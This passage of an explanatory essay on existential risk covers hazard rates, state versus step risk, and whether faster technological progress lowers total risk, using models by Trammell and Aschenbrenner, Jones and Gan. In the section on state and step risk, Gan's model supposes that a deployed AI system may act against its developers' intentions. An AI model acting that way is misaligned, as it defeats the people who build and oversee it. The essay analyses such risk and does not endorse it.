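# Does Faster Technological Progress Lower Existential Risk? Hazard Rates That Depend on Technology Rather Than Time

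## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and the two kinds of danger

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a loss of human welfare as complete and permanent as extinction. The possible causes most often cited include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), all of which are products of technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that slowing this progress typically does not make long-term survival more likely, though many people conclude that it would. If the danger in a given year depends on which technologies exist, a society that moves faster spends fewer years at each dangerous stage. Whether they are right depends on how yearly danger adds up over a long future and on what determines that danger.

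### From a yearly chance to a total

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, people alive at the start of any year face a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe that year.

Adding up the hazard rate over a stretch of time gives the cumulative risk, written X. On a graph with time along the bottom and the hazard rate up the side, X is the area under the curve. The probability of survival, S, follows from it:

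S = e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for 100 years, X = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and S = e^(−0.1), which is 90.5 percent. Multiplying the yearly chance of survival, 0.999, by itself a hundred times also gives 0.905. The chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent rather than 10 because a civilization that perishes in year 20 faces no risk in later years.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model to study how a regulator might pace AI development, and does the same calculation in months. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives X = 0.12 and a catastrophe probability of about 11 percent. X and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal when the risk is small, but they diverge as it grows. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure also in Gan's paper, corresponds to an X of about 1.386, and X can grow without limit while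 the probability approaches 100 percent.

X is useful because its parts add. Suppose a future contains ten years with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. Those years contribute 0.1 to X whether they fall in this century or around the year 5000. Either way, a change that removed them would multiply the probability of survival by e^(0.1), or about 1.105, provided that probability is not zero.

Published risk estimates are usually per century and need converting to annual hazard rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects several from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), including about 1 in 1,000,000 per century for an asteroid strike and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the hazard rates are about 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 per year.

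### When the total stays finite

Any modest hazard rate looks tolerable over a century, but the risk keeps accumulating after that. Since S = e^(−X), the probability of never suffering the catastrophe is above zero only if X, added up over all future time, is finite.

A constant hazard rate fails this test however small it is, because every year adds the same amount to X. A hazard rate that keeps falling towards zero can also fail, though this is less obvious. The table shows four hypothetical futures, each starting at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, where t is the number of years from now.

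| Hazard rate | Survival to 1,000 years | To 10,000 years | To 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 percent | 36.8% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t: 0.1/(100 + t) | 78.7% | 63.0% | 39.8% | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t²: 10/(100 + t)² | 91.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Halves every century | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

In the second row, the hazard rate falls to about one in ten million after a million years, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. Each time the quantity 100 + t doubles, X grows by about 0.07. The first doubling takes a century, the second takes two centuries and the third takes four, but the doublings never stop, so X grows without limit. A hazard rate that falls as a power of t gives a finite X only if it falls faster than 1/t.

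The last two rows both pass. The fourth row's rate halves every century and eventually falls far below the third's, which follows 1/t². But the fourth still ends up with a lower chance of survival, because it accumulates more risk early on, when the rates are still high. So whether X is finite depends on the far future, while most of its size may depend on the next few centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, loosely, that catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is on track to become ever safer. They apply this condition to human-caused catastrophes. Natural dangers such as supervolcanoes would presumably end humanity eventually anyway, and the two cite an estimate that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year. They use "survival" to mean escaping human-caused dangers and then having a very long expected future.

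None of this shows that the hazard rate will fall fast enough. Whether it will is an empirical question. One version of the claim that it will, known as the time of perils hypothesis, is that the rate is high now but will be very low later.

### Dates and technology levels

A forecaster can write down the same falling hazard rate in two ways, and the choice turns out to matter a great deal.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 0.2 percent until 2100 and 0.01 percent afterwards. This description makes the hazard rate a function of the date. We could instead make it a function of technology, so that the rate is 0.2 percent while laboratories can build new pathogens and nobody can detect an outbreak early, and 0.01 percent once early detection works, which we expect in 2100. Both descriptions give the same curve and the same X. But if faster research brings early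 detection in 2080, the rate stays at 0.2 percent until 2100 under the first description and drops twenty years sooner under the second.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with the second kind of description. They write the hazard rate as δ(A), where A is the technology level, a single index of all technology that affects the risk. Each level includes both dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines, disease surveillance and the means to run a quarantine. A higher level can therefore be more or less dangerous than the one before it, depending on whether the new dangers outweigh the new protections. In their basic model, A rises without limit and the hazard rate is above zero at every level.

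It is hard to find a real hazard that depends only on technology or only on time. The arrival rate of large asteroids is about as independent of technology as a hazard can be, but even there the damage depends on whether anyone can deflect one. Human institutions are harder to classify, because a treaty or a habit of restraint may result partly from technology and partly from the passage of time, and it is not clear how much each contributes.

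### State risk and step risk

Even if the hazard comes entirely from technology, it could come from having a technology or from getting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord took the distinction up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. (EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits Bostrom with originating it, while noting some earlier mentions.)

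State risk builds up with each year spent in a given condition. The standard example is an asteroid strike. The EA Forum page points out that, without deflection, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war between states that keep large arsenals is also a state risk, because it requires no new invention and each further year adds another chance for it to happen.

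Step risk, which Ord and others call transition risk, comes from moving to a new technology level. One example is the first run of an untested technology, where the danger comes from switching it on and is over if all goes well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in conference slides on the same paper, mention a laboratory doing frontier virology and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. Bostrom compares this kind of risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk.

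A step risk still raises the hazard rate. If every new level carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and society reaches one level per decade, the hazard rate averages roughly 0.1 percent a year. If society reaches two levels per decade, the average doubles. But the total risk of getting through ten levels is about 10 percent at either speed, so here an observer can't infer the total risk from a rising hazard rate.

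The difference shows up when someone proposes to slow down. Gan models an AI laboratory that faces both kinds of hazard. A deployed system may act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Training a stronger system carries a separate danger that depends on how far the frontier moves. In this model, slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard where it was. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the systems already in use go on being dangerous. (Gan also allows time to be useful, because safety research can lower both hazards.)

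State risks and transition risks call for opposing responses. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about *The Precipice* for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, said that state risks need to be addressed as fast as possible and transition risks need to be managed as sustainably as possible.

The EA Forum page argues that most existential risk probably lies in transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be step risks, and human-made risks are the much larger group. This seems too quick, because *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* classes nuclear war and climate change as state risks, and Ord puts each of them at 1 in 1,000 per century, ten times his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. The case that most risk lies in transitions would have to rest on particular technologies, above all AI, for which Ord's estimate is about 10 percent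 this century.

How to sort particular risks is also open to dispute. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts synthetic biology among the step risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as a feature of a technology state that endangers people for as long as the state lasts. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an accident in the first experiment of its kind is a step risk, while the knowledge the experiment produces may remain a state risk for centuries.

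### Acceleration and stagnation

Acceleration here means moving faster along a given technology path, so the dangers and protections all arrive sooner, in the same order and proportions. Speeding up vaccine research while discouraging work on dangerous pathogens is a different policy, called differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that it may well do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all technological progress.

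Acceleration can take three forms. Imagine a society that climbs one technology level every ten years.

- In a **leap ahead**, it wakes up tomorrow with the technology it would otherwise have had in twenty years, and carries on from there at the old pace.
- In a **temporary speed-up**, it climbs the next four levels in twenty years instead of forty and then returns to one level per decade. Every later level still arrives twenty years early.
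- In a **permanent speed-up**, it climbs a level every five years from now on. The tenth level comes 50 years early and the hundredth comes 500 years early.

A research boom followed by a slump that returns society to its old schedule is none of these. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that its effect on cumulative risk is ambiguous, because society reaches some levels of technology early and then stays longer at others.

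Stagnation, the opposite extreme, means staying at one technology level forever. Under pure state risk, this freezes the hazard rate, and a constant rate above zero is the case in the first row of the table. Under pure step risk, stagnation is perfectly safe because no more steps are taken. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier model, noted that it seemed to imply a constant hazard rate if growth stopped for a thousand years. The reader expected the rate to drop to nearly zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. It is hard to reconcile these expectations without first deciding how much danger comes from what already exists. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner complain that a growing literature weighs consumption against risk in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe, and they argue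 that it is not safe if any risky technology already exists.

### The question and four answers

Does faster movement along a given technology path make it more likely or less likely that humanity survives for good?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress typically makes survival more likely because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Those who think the danger lies in the steps between levels reply that speed does not reduce the number of steps and may make each one more dangerous. Another objection is that some protections, such as trust between states or experience with a new technology, take calendar time to develop, so technology can advance faster than they do. And if catastrophe is bound to occur at some level of technology, faster progress may simply end humanity sooner.

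## The view that faster passage lowers total risk

The case for faster progress begins with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, which includes only a hazard rate δ(A) that is above zero at every technology level A, with no government or safety budget. Because A always rises, without limit, society passes through each level exactly once. The hazard rate could climb for centuries, drop, and climb again.

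The central idea predates Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They credit Bostrom with stating it informally in *Superintelligence*, and Ord with doing so in 2024, but they think few people appreciate it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same idea in Aschenbrenner's earlier work as a trade-off in which faster growth brings bigger yearly risks but fewer years of risk. One can accept the idea and still want to slow a particular technology. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable because he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it.

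### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

The obvious way to compute cumulative risk is to go through the calendar. For each moment, find the technology level, find the hazard rate that goes with it, and add:

X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt, from now onwards without end.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner go through the technology levels instead. Since society passes through every level once, adding up the risk level by level has to give the same total. The risk that belongs to a level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time society spends there, and that time depends on how fast society is climbing. At a tenth of a level per year, a level takes ten years. At a fifth of a level per year, it takes five. Time per level is one divided by speed, so

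X = ∫ δ(A) / speed(A) dA, from today's level upwards.

Rewriting the formula this way, called a change of variables, doesn't alter the total. But it puts speed in the denominator, which shows that the total falls as speed rises.

The hazard rate is a chance per year and speed is levels per year, so dividing the hazard rate by speed gives risk per level. A level with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year adds 0.05 to X if society climbs one level per decade, and 0.025 if it climbs two per decade. The numbering of the levels doesn't affect X, because a finer scale has more levels but society spends proportionally less time on each.

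When the hazard rate at each level of technology depends only on what exists at that level, squeezing a century of technology into fifty years makes the hazard curve half as wide but no taller, which halves the area under it. A stockpile of warheads, for example, is no more likely to go off in a given year because engineers designed it a decade sooner. The area would stay roughly the same if the danger came from the steps between levels, because the curve would then also become about twice as tall.

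### Leaps and speed-ups

Suppose first that X is finite, so that society has some chance of surviving for good.

A leap ahead removes a vertical slice from the hazard curve. Everything to the right of the slice shifts left without changing shape, so X falls by exactly the area of the slice. This is true even when the leap takes society to a more dangerous level than the one it left, because society would have reached that level anyway and still spends the same amount of time there.

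Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect for one case, using a richer version of the model in which society also chooses how much to sacrifice for safety. In this case, the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year and growing by 2 percent a year, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A ten-year leap in technology lowers X by about 0.011, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because ten years at about 0.1 percent a year add little risk. A safety measure that halved the hazard rate for the next twenty years would raise the chance of survival slightly more.

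A temporary speed-up shrinks part of the curve. Society moves faster through the affected levels of technology, so it spends less time at each one and the risk there falls in proportion. A leap is the limiting case, where the speed is infinite and society spends no time at the levels in between, which removes that part of the curve entirely.

If a short burst multiplies the speed of progress by m, X falls by the hazard rate times (m − 1) for each year the burst lasts. Doubling the speed for one year at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent therefore lowers X by 0.001, because society covers two years' worth of technology while facing one year of danger instead of two. The benefit of speed depends on society's level of technology when it speeds up. A year saved at a hazard rate of 0.5 percent lowers X five times as much as a year saved at 0.1 percent, and a year saved at a level with almost no danger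 barely lowers it.

If society permanently doubles its speed, X halves and the chance of survival becomes the square root of what it was. A 64 percent chance, for example, would become an 80 percent chance.

The rule does not cover a one-year boom followed by a slump back to the old schedule. In that case, X changes by the hazard rate at the higher technology level minus the rate at the lower level, so the boom does harm if the higher level is more dangerous.

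### When catastrophe is certain at the old pace

If X is infinite, a leap or a temporary speed-up cannot prevent catastrophe. It removes the risk from only a limited range of technology levels. That risk is finite, and subtracting a finite amount from an infinite total leaves an infinite total. The leap or speed-up may still change when the catastrophe happens, which matters a good deal to the people alive at the time.

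So Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion doesn't depend on whether survival is possible. In their model, a temporary acceleration raises the chance of survival if there is one, and otherwise leaves it at zero.

The model gives no reason to believe that danger will ever fall, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves point out. If progress has raised the hazard rate so far, then people who speed it up for the sake of survival are acting, in their words, "on the blind hope" that the trend eventually reverses. The expected benefit also shrinks as the probability that X is finite falls. Someone who puts that probability at one in five, and otherwise accepts the figures above, should value the ten-year leap at about 0.14 percentage points of survival probability rather than 0.7.

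A permanent acceleration, unlike a temporary one, can make an infinite cumulative hazard finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 divided by A, the level of technology, and A is 100 today, so that the rate starts at 0.1 percent a year. If A rises by one each year, the hazard rate after t years is 0.1/(100 + t), which falls so slowly that the chance of surviving for ever is zero. If progress instead keeps accelerating, so that A after t years is (100 + t)²/100, the hazard rate at each level of technology is the same as before, but it now falls like 1/t² over time, and the chance of surviving for ever is 90.5 percent.

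Doubling the speed would not have achieved this, because it only halves X, and half of an infinite total is still infinite. To give such a society a chance of surviving, the ratio of the new speed to the old has to grow without limit as technology advances. It is hard to think of a policy available today that would reliably have that effect.

### Why an acceleration can look harmful

In the model, the people who live through an acceleration may see nothing but extra danger. Consider a hypothetical society with three stages of technology ahead of it. At its present pace, it will face a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for 50 years, then 0.5 percent for 40 years, then 0.05 percent for 100 years, and after that none. (The model does not allow a hazard rate of exactly zero, but one that fell away very quickly would give nearly the same numbers.)

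The three stages contribute 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05 to X, for a total of 0.30. This gives a 74.1 percent chance of survival. Two thirds of the risk falls in the forty years of the second stage.

If the society doubles its speed through the second stage, it spends twenty years there instead of forty. X falls to 0.20 and the chance of survival rises to 81.9 percent. If it doubles its speed through the first stage instead, it saves 25 years, but the hazard rate in that stage is much lower, so X falls only to 0.275 and the chance of survival rises to 76.0 percent. The table gives the chance that the society survives to various dates.

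| | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 70 | Year 90 | Year 190 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 97.5% | 95.1% | 86.1% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
| Double speed through the second stage | 97.5% | 95.1% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 81.9% |
| Double speed through the first stage | 97.5% | 86.1% | 79.7% | 78.9% | 76.0% |

Speeding through the second stage never lowers the chance that the society has survived to a given date, but speeding through the first stage does. It brings the most dangerous period forward from year 50 to year 25, and from then until about year 87 the society is less likely to have survived than it would have been at the original pace. After that, it is more likely to have survived.

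If a thousand societies took each path, 760 of the fast ones and 741 of the slow ones would survive in the end. In year 50, however, 951 of the slow ones would remain, compared with 861 of the fast ones. An observer who compared them then would have good statistical grounds for saying that fast progress destroys societies, but the slow ones would not yet have entered the second stage, while the fast ones would be more than halfway through it.

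In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the possibility of an "illusion of risky growth". Whenever the hazard rate is rising around the current technology level, an acceleration brings the rise forward. People correctly notice that the world has become more dangerous, but they cannot observe the benefit, which is that some dangerous years that would have come later never happen. Aschenbrenner's essay for general readers, *Securing posterity* in Works in Progress, graphs risk over time as an upside-down U, with a dot for where we might be now. If we are on the rising side of such a curve, we should expect faster progress to feel dangerous whether or not it lowers total risk.

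A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed the same pattern in that earlier model's graphs, where accelerated growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. The reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years, when most discussions of AI risk look 20 to 100 years ahead and assume that by then humanity will either be extinct or have built safe advanced AI.

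I think this question has a different answer depending on what the horizon stands for.

If the danger will be over within a century, a hundred-year graph covers the whole hazard curve, and in this model acceleration lowers the total risk over those hundred years. If the danger will last longer, the graph ends before the comparison is complete, as a graph ending in year 50 would for the hypothetical society above.

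People also have reason to care about the next few decades because they will be living in them. A member of the hypothetical society who expects to live another fifty years has a 4.9 percent chance of dying in the catastrophe at the original pace and a 13.9 percent chance if the society hurries through the first stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. On this view, caution now can follow from concern for the near term, though it is more commonly associated with worry about the distant future.

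All of this assumes that hazard rates depend on the level of technology. If they depended on the date instead, X would be 0.30 at any speed of progress. Someone who holds a forecast of the risk "this century" fixed while asking how faster progress would change it has assumed, perhaps unintentionally, that the risk depends on the date.

The hazard may depend partly on calendar time and partly on technology. If the two parts simply add, acceleration reduces the risk from the technology-dependent part and leaves the rest unchanged. But acceleration can fail to lower total risk if a protection against technological danger depends on calendar time, because technology may then advance faster than the protection.

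### Why standing still is not safe

If technology stagnates, the speed in the formula is zero, so X is infinite and lasting survival is impossible, even if continued progress would have led to safety.

The advantage of continuing can take centuries to appear. Suppose the three-stage society stops before the second stage and permanently faces a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Its chance of surviving to year 90 is 91.4 percent, compared with 77.9 percent if it had continued. The two chances are equal in year 300. By year 1,000, the chance of having survived is 36.8 percent for the society that stopped and still 74.1 percent for the one that continued.

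The proof that stagnation is fatal has practical force only when combined with an estimate of how dangerous the frozen level of technology is. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival halves every 693 years, while at one in ten million a year it halves about every seven million years. A frozen world whose human-made hazard rate was far below the natural one would lose very little in practice, although its X would still be infinite.

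One response is to prefer a safer level of technology than the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a huge setback that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but the world would largely have to go through the nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialization and biotechnological hazards of the following century again. If this kept happening, they write, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

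If the setbacks continue, each new passage through that century lowers the chance of long-run survival. Suppose, for illustration, that one passage carries a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving ten passages is then 35 percent, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 0.5 percent. Even one setback can make a large difference. If the three-stage society collapses back to the beginning after completing its second stage, its chance of surviving from that point drops from 95.1 percent to 74.1 percent.

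The thought experiment assumes that a second twentieth century would be about as dangerous as the first. Survivors who remembered the first might build fewer warheads, or they might build them sooner because they already knew how. The thought experiment also assumes that the world starts growing again. A world that returned to 1924 and stayed there would have a constant hazard rate, which might be very low, but it would also have the poverty and disease of the time.

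The 2024 version of the paper derives the danger of stagnation from its result about speed, almost as an afterthought, but the December 2025 version makes that danger central. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now ask which speed of technological growth minimises cumulative risk, and they conclude that this speed is typically above zero and may easily be high. A society faces a trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk only if it is growing faster than this, because at lower speeds, accelerating would increase consumption and reduce risk.

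This claim is more careful than the one that accompanied the earlier work, because it allows that growth can be too fast. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner had rejected the choice between safe stagnation and risky growth, arguing instead that stagnation is the risky option and growth leads to safety.

In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that permanent stagnation can reduce step risk, because society then never carries out the more advanced experiments. They also grant that speed itself may add danger, which can put an upper limit on the safest speed. But they hold that the safest speed stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

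This is because state risk is divided by speed. If the three-stage society moves at half its original speed throughout, X doubles to 0.60 and the chance of survival is 54.9 percent. At a tenth of the original speed, X is 3 and the chance is 5 percent. As the speed approaches zero, the state risk grows without limit, while slowing down can avoid only a finite amount of step risk. Some positive speed must therefore be better than stopping, provided that X is finite at some speed.

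The safest speed could be above zero but still very low. Suppose that the step part of the total risk doubles whenever speed doubles, while the state part halves. Then a world with a hundredth of the state risk has a safest speed a tenth as high. Even a tiny state risk rules out complete stagnation as the safest policy, but it doesn't show that the present speed is too low. Showing that would require estimating the two kinds of risk separately. Gan, who cites the January 2026 version, uses this separation to compare rules on AI development.

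### What the result depends on

The mathematics is simple and, given its premises, hard to fault. The premises are another matter.

This view requires a single index, A, to represent all the technology that affects the hazard rate. If faster progress changes the order in which dangers and protections arrive, a given value of A no longer corresponds to a single state of the world, so the hazard rate δ(A) no longer has a definite value.

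Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration of everything that determines the hazard rate. In the three-stage society, an unbalanced acceleration can lower or raise the chance of survival. If the inventions that begin the dangerous second stage arrive 25 years early but the protections that end it arrive on the original date, the second stage lasts 65 years instead of 40. X rises to 0.40, and the chance of survival falls from 74.1 to 67.0 percent. If only the protections arrive 25 years early, the second stage lasts 15 years and the chance of survival is 83.9 percent. Bringing both forward by 25 years gives the 76.0 percent in the table.

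Real policies are unlikely to meet this condition. A government that subsidizes computer chips or expands its universities speeds up some fields more than others, so dangers and protections would move forward by the same number of years only by coincidence. The result is more useful as a baseline. In this model, bringing everything forward together does no harm, so anyone who objects to a particular acceleration has to argue that it is uneven or dispute one of the other premises.

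One of those, which is easy to overlook, is that the speed of progress at later levels must stay as it was. If a society rushes through the first stage by using up money or talent that it would have needed in the second, it may spend longer in the second stage. Five extra years there would cancel the benefit of the 25 years saved earlier. Waiting can also lower total risk. Ten more years in the first stage add 0.01 to X, but X still falls overall if they shorten the second stage by more than two years.

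Technology must also keep advancing. The change of variables works because society passes through each level of technology once, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude any shock severe enough to cause technological stagnation or recession. A disaster that kills much of humanity but not all of it could send the survivors back through levels they had already passed. If faster progress makes such a disaster more likely, the risk of repeating those levels offsets some or all of the benefit of speed. In the three-stage society, suppose that doubling the speed through the first stage also creates a risk of one collapse, at the end of the second stage, back to the very beginning. If the chance of that collapse is more than about one in nine, the society would have been safer at its original pace.

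Finally, the view holds only if speed adds no danger of its own. This is a reasonable simplification for state risks, but much less so for step risks, where people running the first test of a technology may take a larger risk because they are in a hurry.

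## The view that the danger lies in the steps

In the basic model, a leap through all future technology at once would be the safest event possible, because society would spend no time at any dangerous level. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* found this hard to believe, and thought that a world that reached the end of growth in an instant would still run a large risk of extinction. The same reader expected a thousand-year halt to bring the hazard rate close to zero. Both remarks rest on the idea that danger comes from doing things for the first time, which a leap would still involve because it skips only the years between inventions.

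The best argument for this idea is that people know least about a technology when it is new. In an early draft of *Life and Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2010) notes that people used radium in drinks and makeup before they understood radioactivity, and that they also thought thalidomide, lead paint and asbestos were safe at first. Technologies already in use have a record that the next invention lacks. For example, the world has had nuclear weapons since 1945 without an existential catastrophe, which is some evidence about how dangerous a year with them can be.

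Not all of Jones's examples fit this view, though. Adopting asbestos was a mistaken step, but most of the damage built up in the state that followed, over decades of use. People would have suffered less if medical knowledge had advanced faster.

### The urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. A ball cannot be put back in the urn, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

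Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Any science student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and batteries in the world.

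The urn gives a simple reason to think that speed doesn't matter. A ball's color is fixed before anyone reaches in, so drawing a black ball ten years later doesn't turn it white. Likewise, the physics of the chain reaction was the same in 1933 as in 1943.

Bostrom's hypothesis is more limited than the image. He proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world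 output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, for which Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis. He considers it an open question whether the main version is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Bostrom's urn to illustrate danger that comes from development. The urn fits only in part, because Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. If bombs became easy to make, the vulnerable period would begin with that discovery and end when protection became affordable or people lost the ability to make the bombs. The danger would build up each year during that period, so it would be a state risk, although a step started it.

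For a mild danger of this kind, faster progress helps in the way the last section described. At a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of surviving a twenty-year danger period is 90.5 percent, and getting through it in ten years raises that to 95.1 percent. But if the hazard rate is 50 percent a year, the chance of surviving twenty years is about 0.005 percent, and halving the time raises it only to 0.7 percent. If the danger is as severe as the black ball Bostrom has in mind, survival depends almost entirely on whether the ball is drawn at all.

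### Russian roulette

Jones built the same gamble into models of economic growth. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) examines how growth should change when new technologies can end lives as well as save them. The simplest version of the model, set out in a draft of the article (Jones 2013), is a game of Russian roulette. Each generation lives for one period and decides only whether to do research. Research usually succeeds and raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but with a small probability, π, it causes a disaster that kills the generation. A generation that does no research keeps the consumption it inherited and faces no risk.

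Research is worth the gamble, approximately, as long as

growth from a success > π / (1 − π) × v,

where v is the value of a period of life as a multiple of consumption in that period. If a success brings 2 percent growth and v is 6, the generation should accept a risk of up to about 1 in 300.

Whether research ever stops depends on how v changes as people get richer. If extra consumption loses its appeal only slowly, v stays the same and research can go on for ever. Under assumptions that economists use more often, v rises with wealth. Poor generations then do research, but a rich enough generation stops for good because life has become too valuable to risk for a little more consumption.

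The disaster in this simple version kills only one generation, and a new one follows it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same structure to an existential catastrophe. If each 1 percent rise in the technology level carries the same chance of catastrophe, the hazard rate is proportional to the growth rate of technology. Steady growth then produces a constant hazard rate, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. If technology has long grown at about the same rate, anyone who believes the hazard rate has risen must also believe that each step has become more dangerous.

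Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal as Jones (2024), makes a similar calculation for AI. Suppose that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year of use, and that each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. (Jones calls the risk figure completely made up.) After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T) and the chance of survival is e^(−0.01T). Combining the two removes T:

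chance of survival = (growth factor of consumption)^(−0.1).

A doubling of consumption therefore carries a 6.7 percent chance of extinction. At 10 percent growth, the doubling takes seven years. If growth and yearly risk were both twice as high, it would take three and a half years and carry the same risk. Calendar time plays no part in the model, because Jones treats T as the intensity of use and has all the growth and risk arrive at once.

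How long society should use the AI again depends on v. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American today, based on a year of life being worth around $250,000 and annual consumption of around $40,000. With the figures above, society should keep using the AI until v reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk. If v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, reaching 10 takes 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If v rises roughly in line with consumption, it takes 4.5 years, makes people 57 percent richer and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5, which is already below today's v, so society should not use the AI at all.

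These results concern how much risk is worth accepting in return for consumption. Anyone who only wanted to minimize risk would do no research in the first model and never switch on the AI in the second, because Jones included no danger from existing technologies in either model.

### Stopping and slowing

Stopping and slowing down have quite different effects on step risk, although stopping looks like an extreme form of slowing down in everyday arguments about technology. Slowing down only delays the later steps, while stopping prevents them.

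Suppose twenty steps lie ahead, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and nothing else is dangerous. The table gives the chance of surviving to various dates.

| | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Year 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps per decade | 90.4% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| One step per decade | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| One step every two decades | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
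| One step per decade, stopping after five | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

By year 100, the slowest society and the one that stopped have each taken five steps, so their records are the same. The slow society then takes another fifteen. Going slowly lets many of its people live out their lives before the later steps, but it doesn't improve the society's chance of surviving for good.

If the supply of equally dangerous steps is endless, society eventually perishes at any positive speed of progress, and it can survive only by stopping permanently.

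The stop does have to be permanent. If a ban holds for thirty years and then fails, the world takes the step anyway, and in Jones's models such a delay doesn't change the total risk. In Bostrom's world of easy bombs, the government would have to close every university physics department without explaining why, and some of the dismissed physicists would eventually guess the reason. Careless employees and spies would spread the secret, and scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves.

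On the pure step view, therefore, halving the pace of research does nothing for long-run survival. A government might conceivably achieve that slowdown, but the policy that would work has to hold everywhere and permanently.

### When speed changes the danger of a step

Many people who want to slow technological progress would answer that haste makes each step more dangerous. Jones writes in a 2010 draft that the paper is at some level about speed limits, because people can drive slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. But in the draft's simple model, the death rate is proportional to the growth rate. A driver who faces twice the danger per hour at twice the speed spends half as long on the road, so the total danger of the journey stays the same. Driving faster makes the whole journey more dangerous only if the danger per hour rises more than proportionally with speed.

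Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula covers all these cases. Leaving aside spending on safety, and treating every level as equally dangerous, it is

hazard rate = k × speed^ζ,

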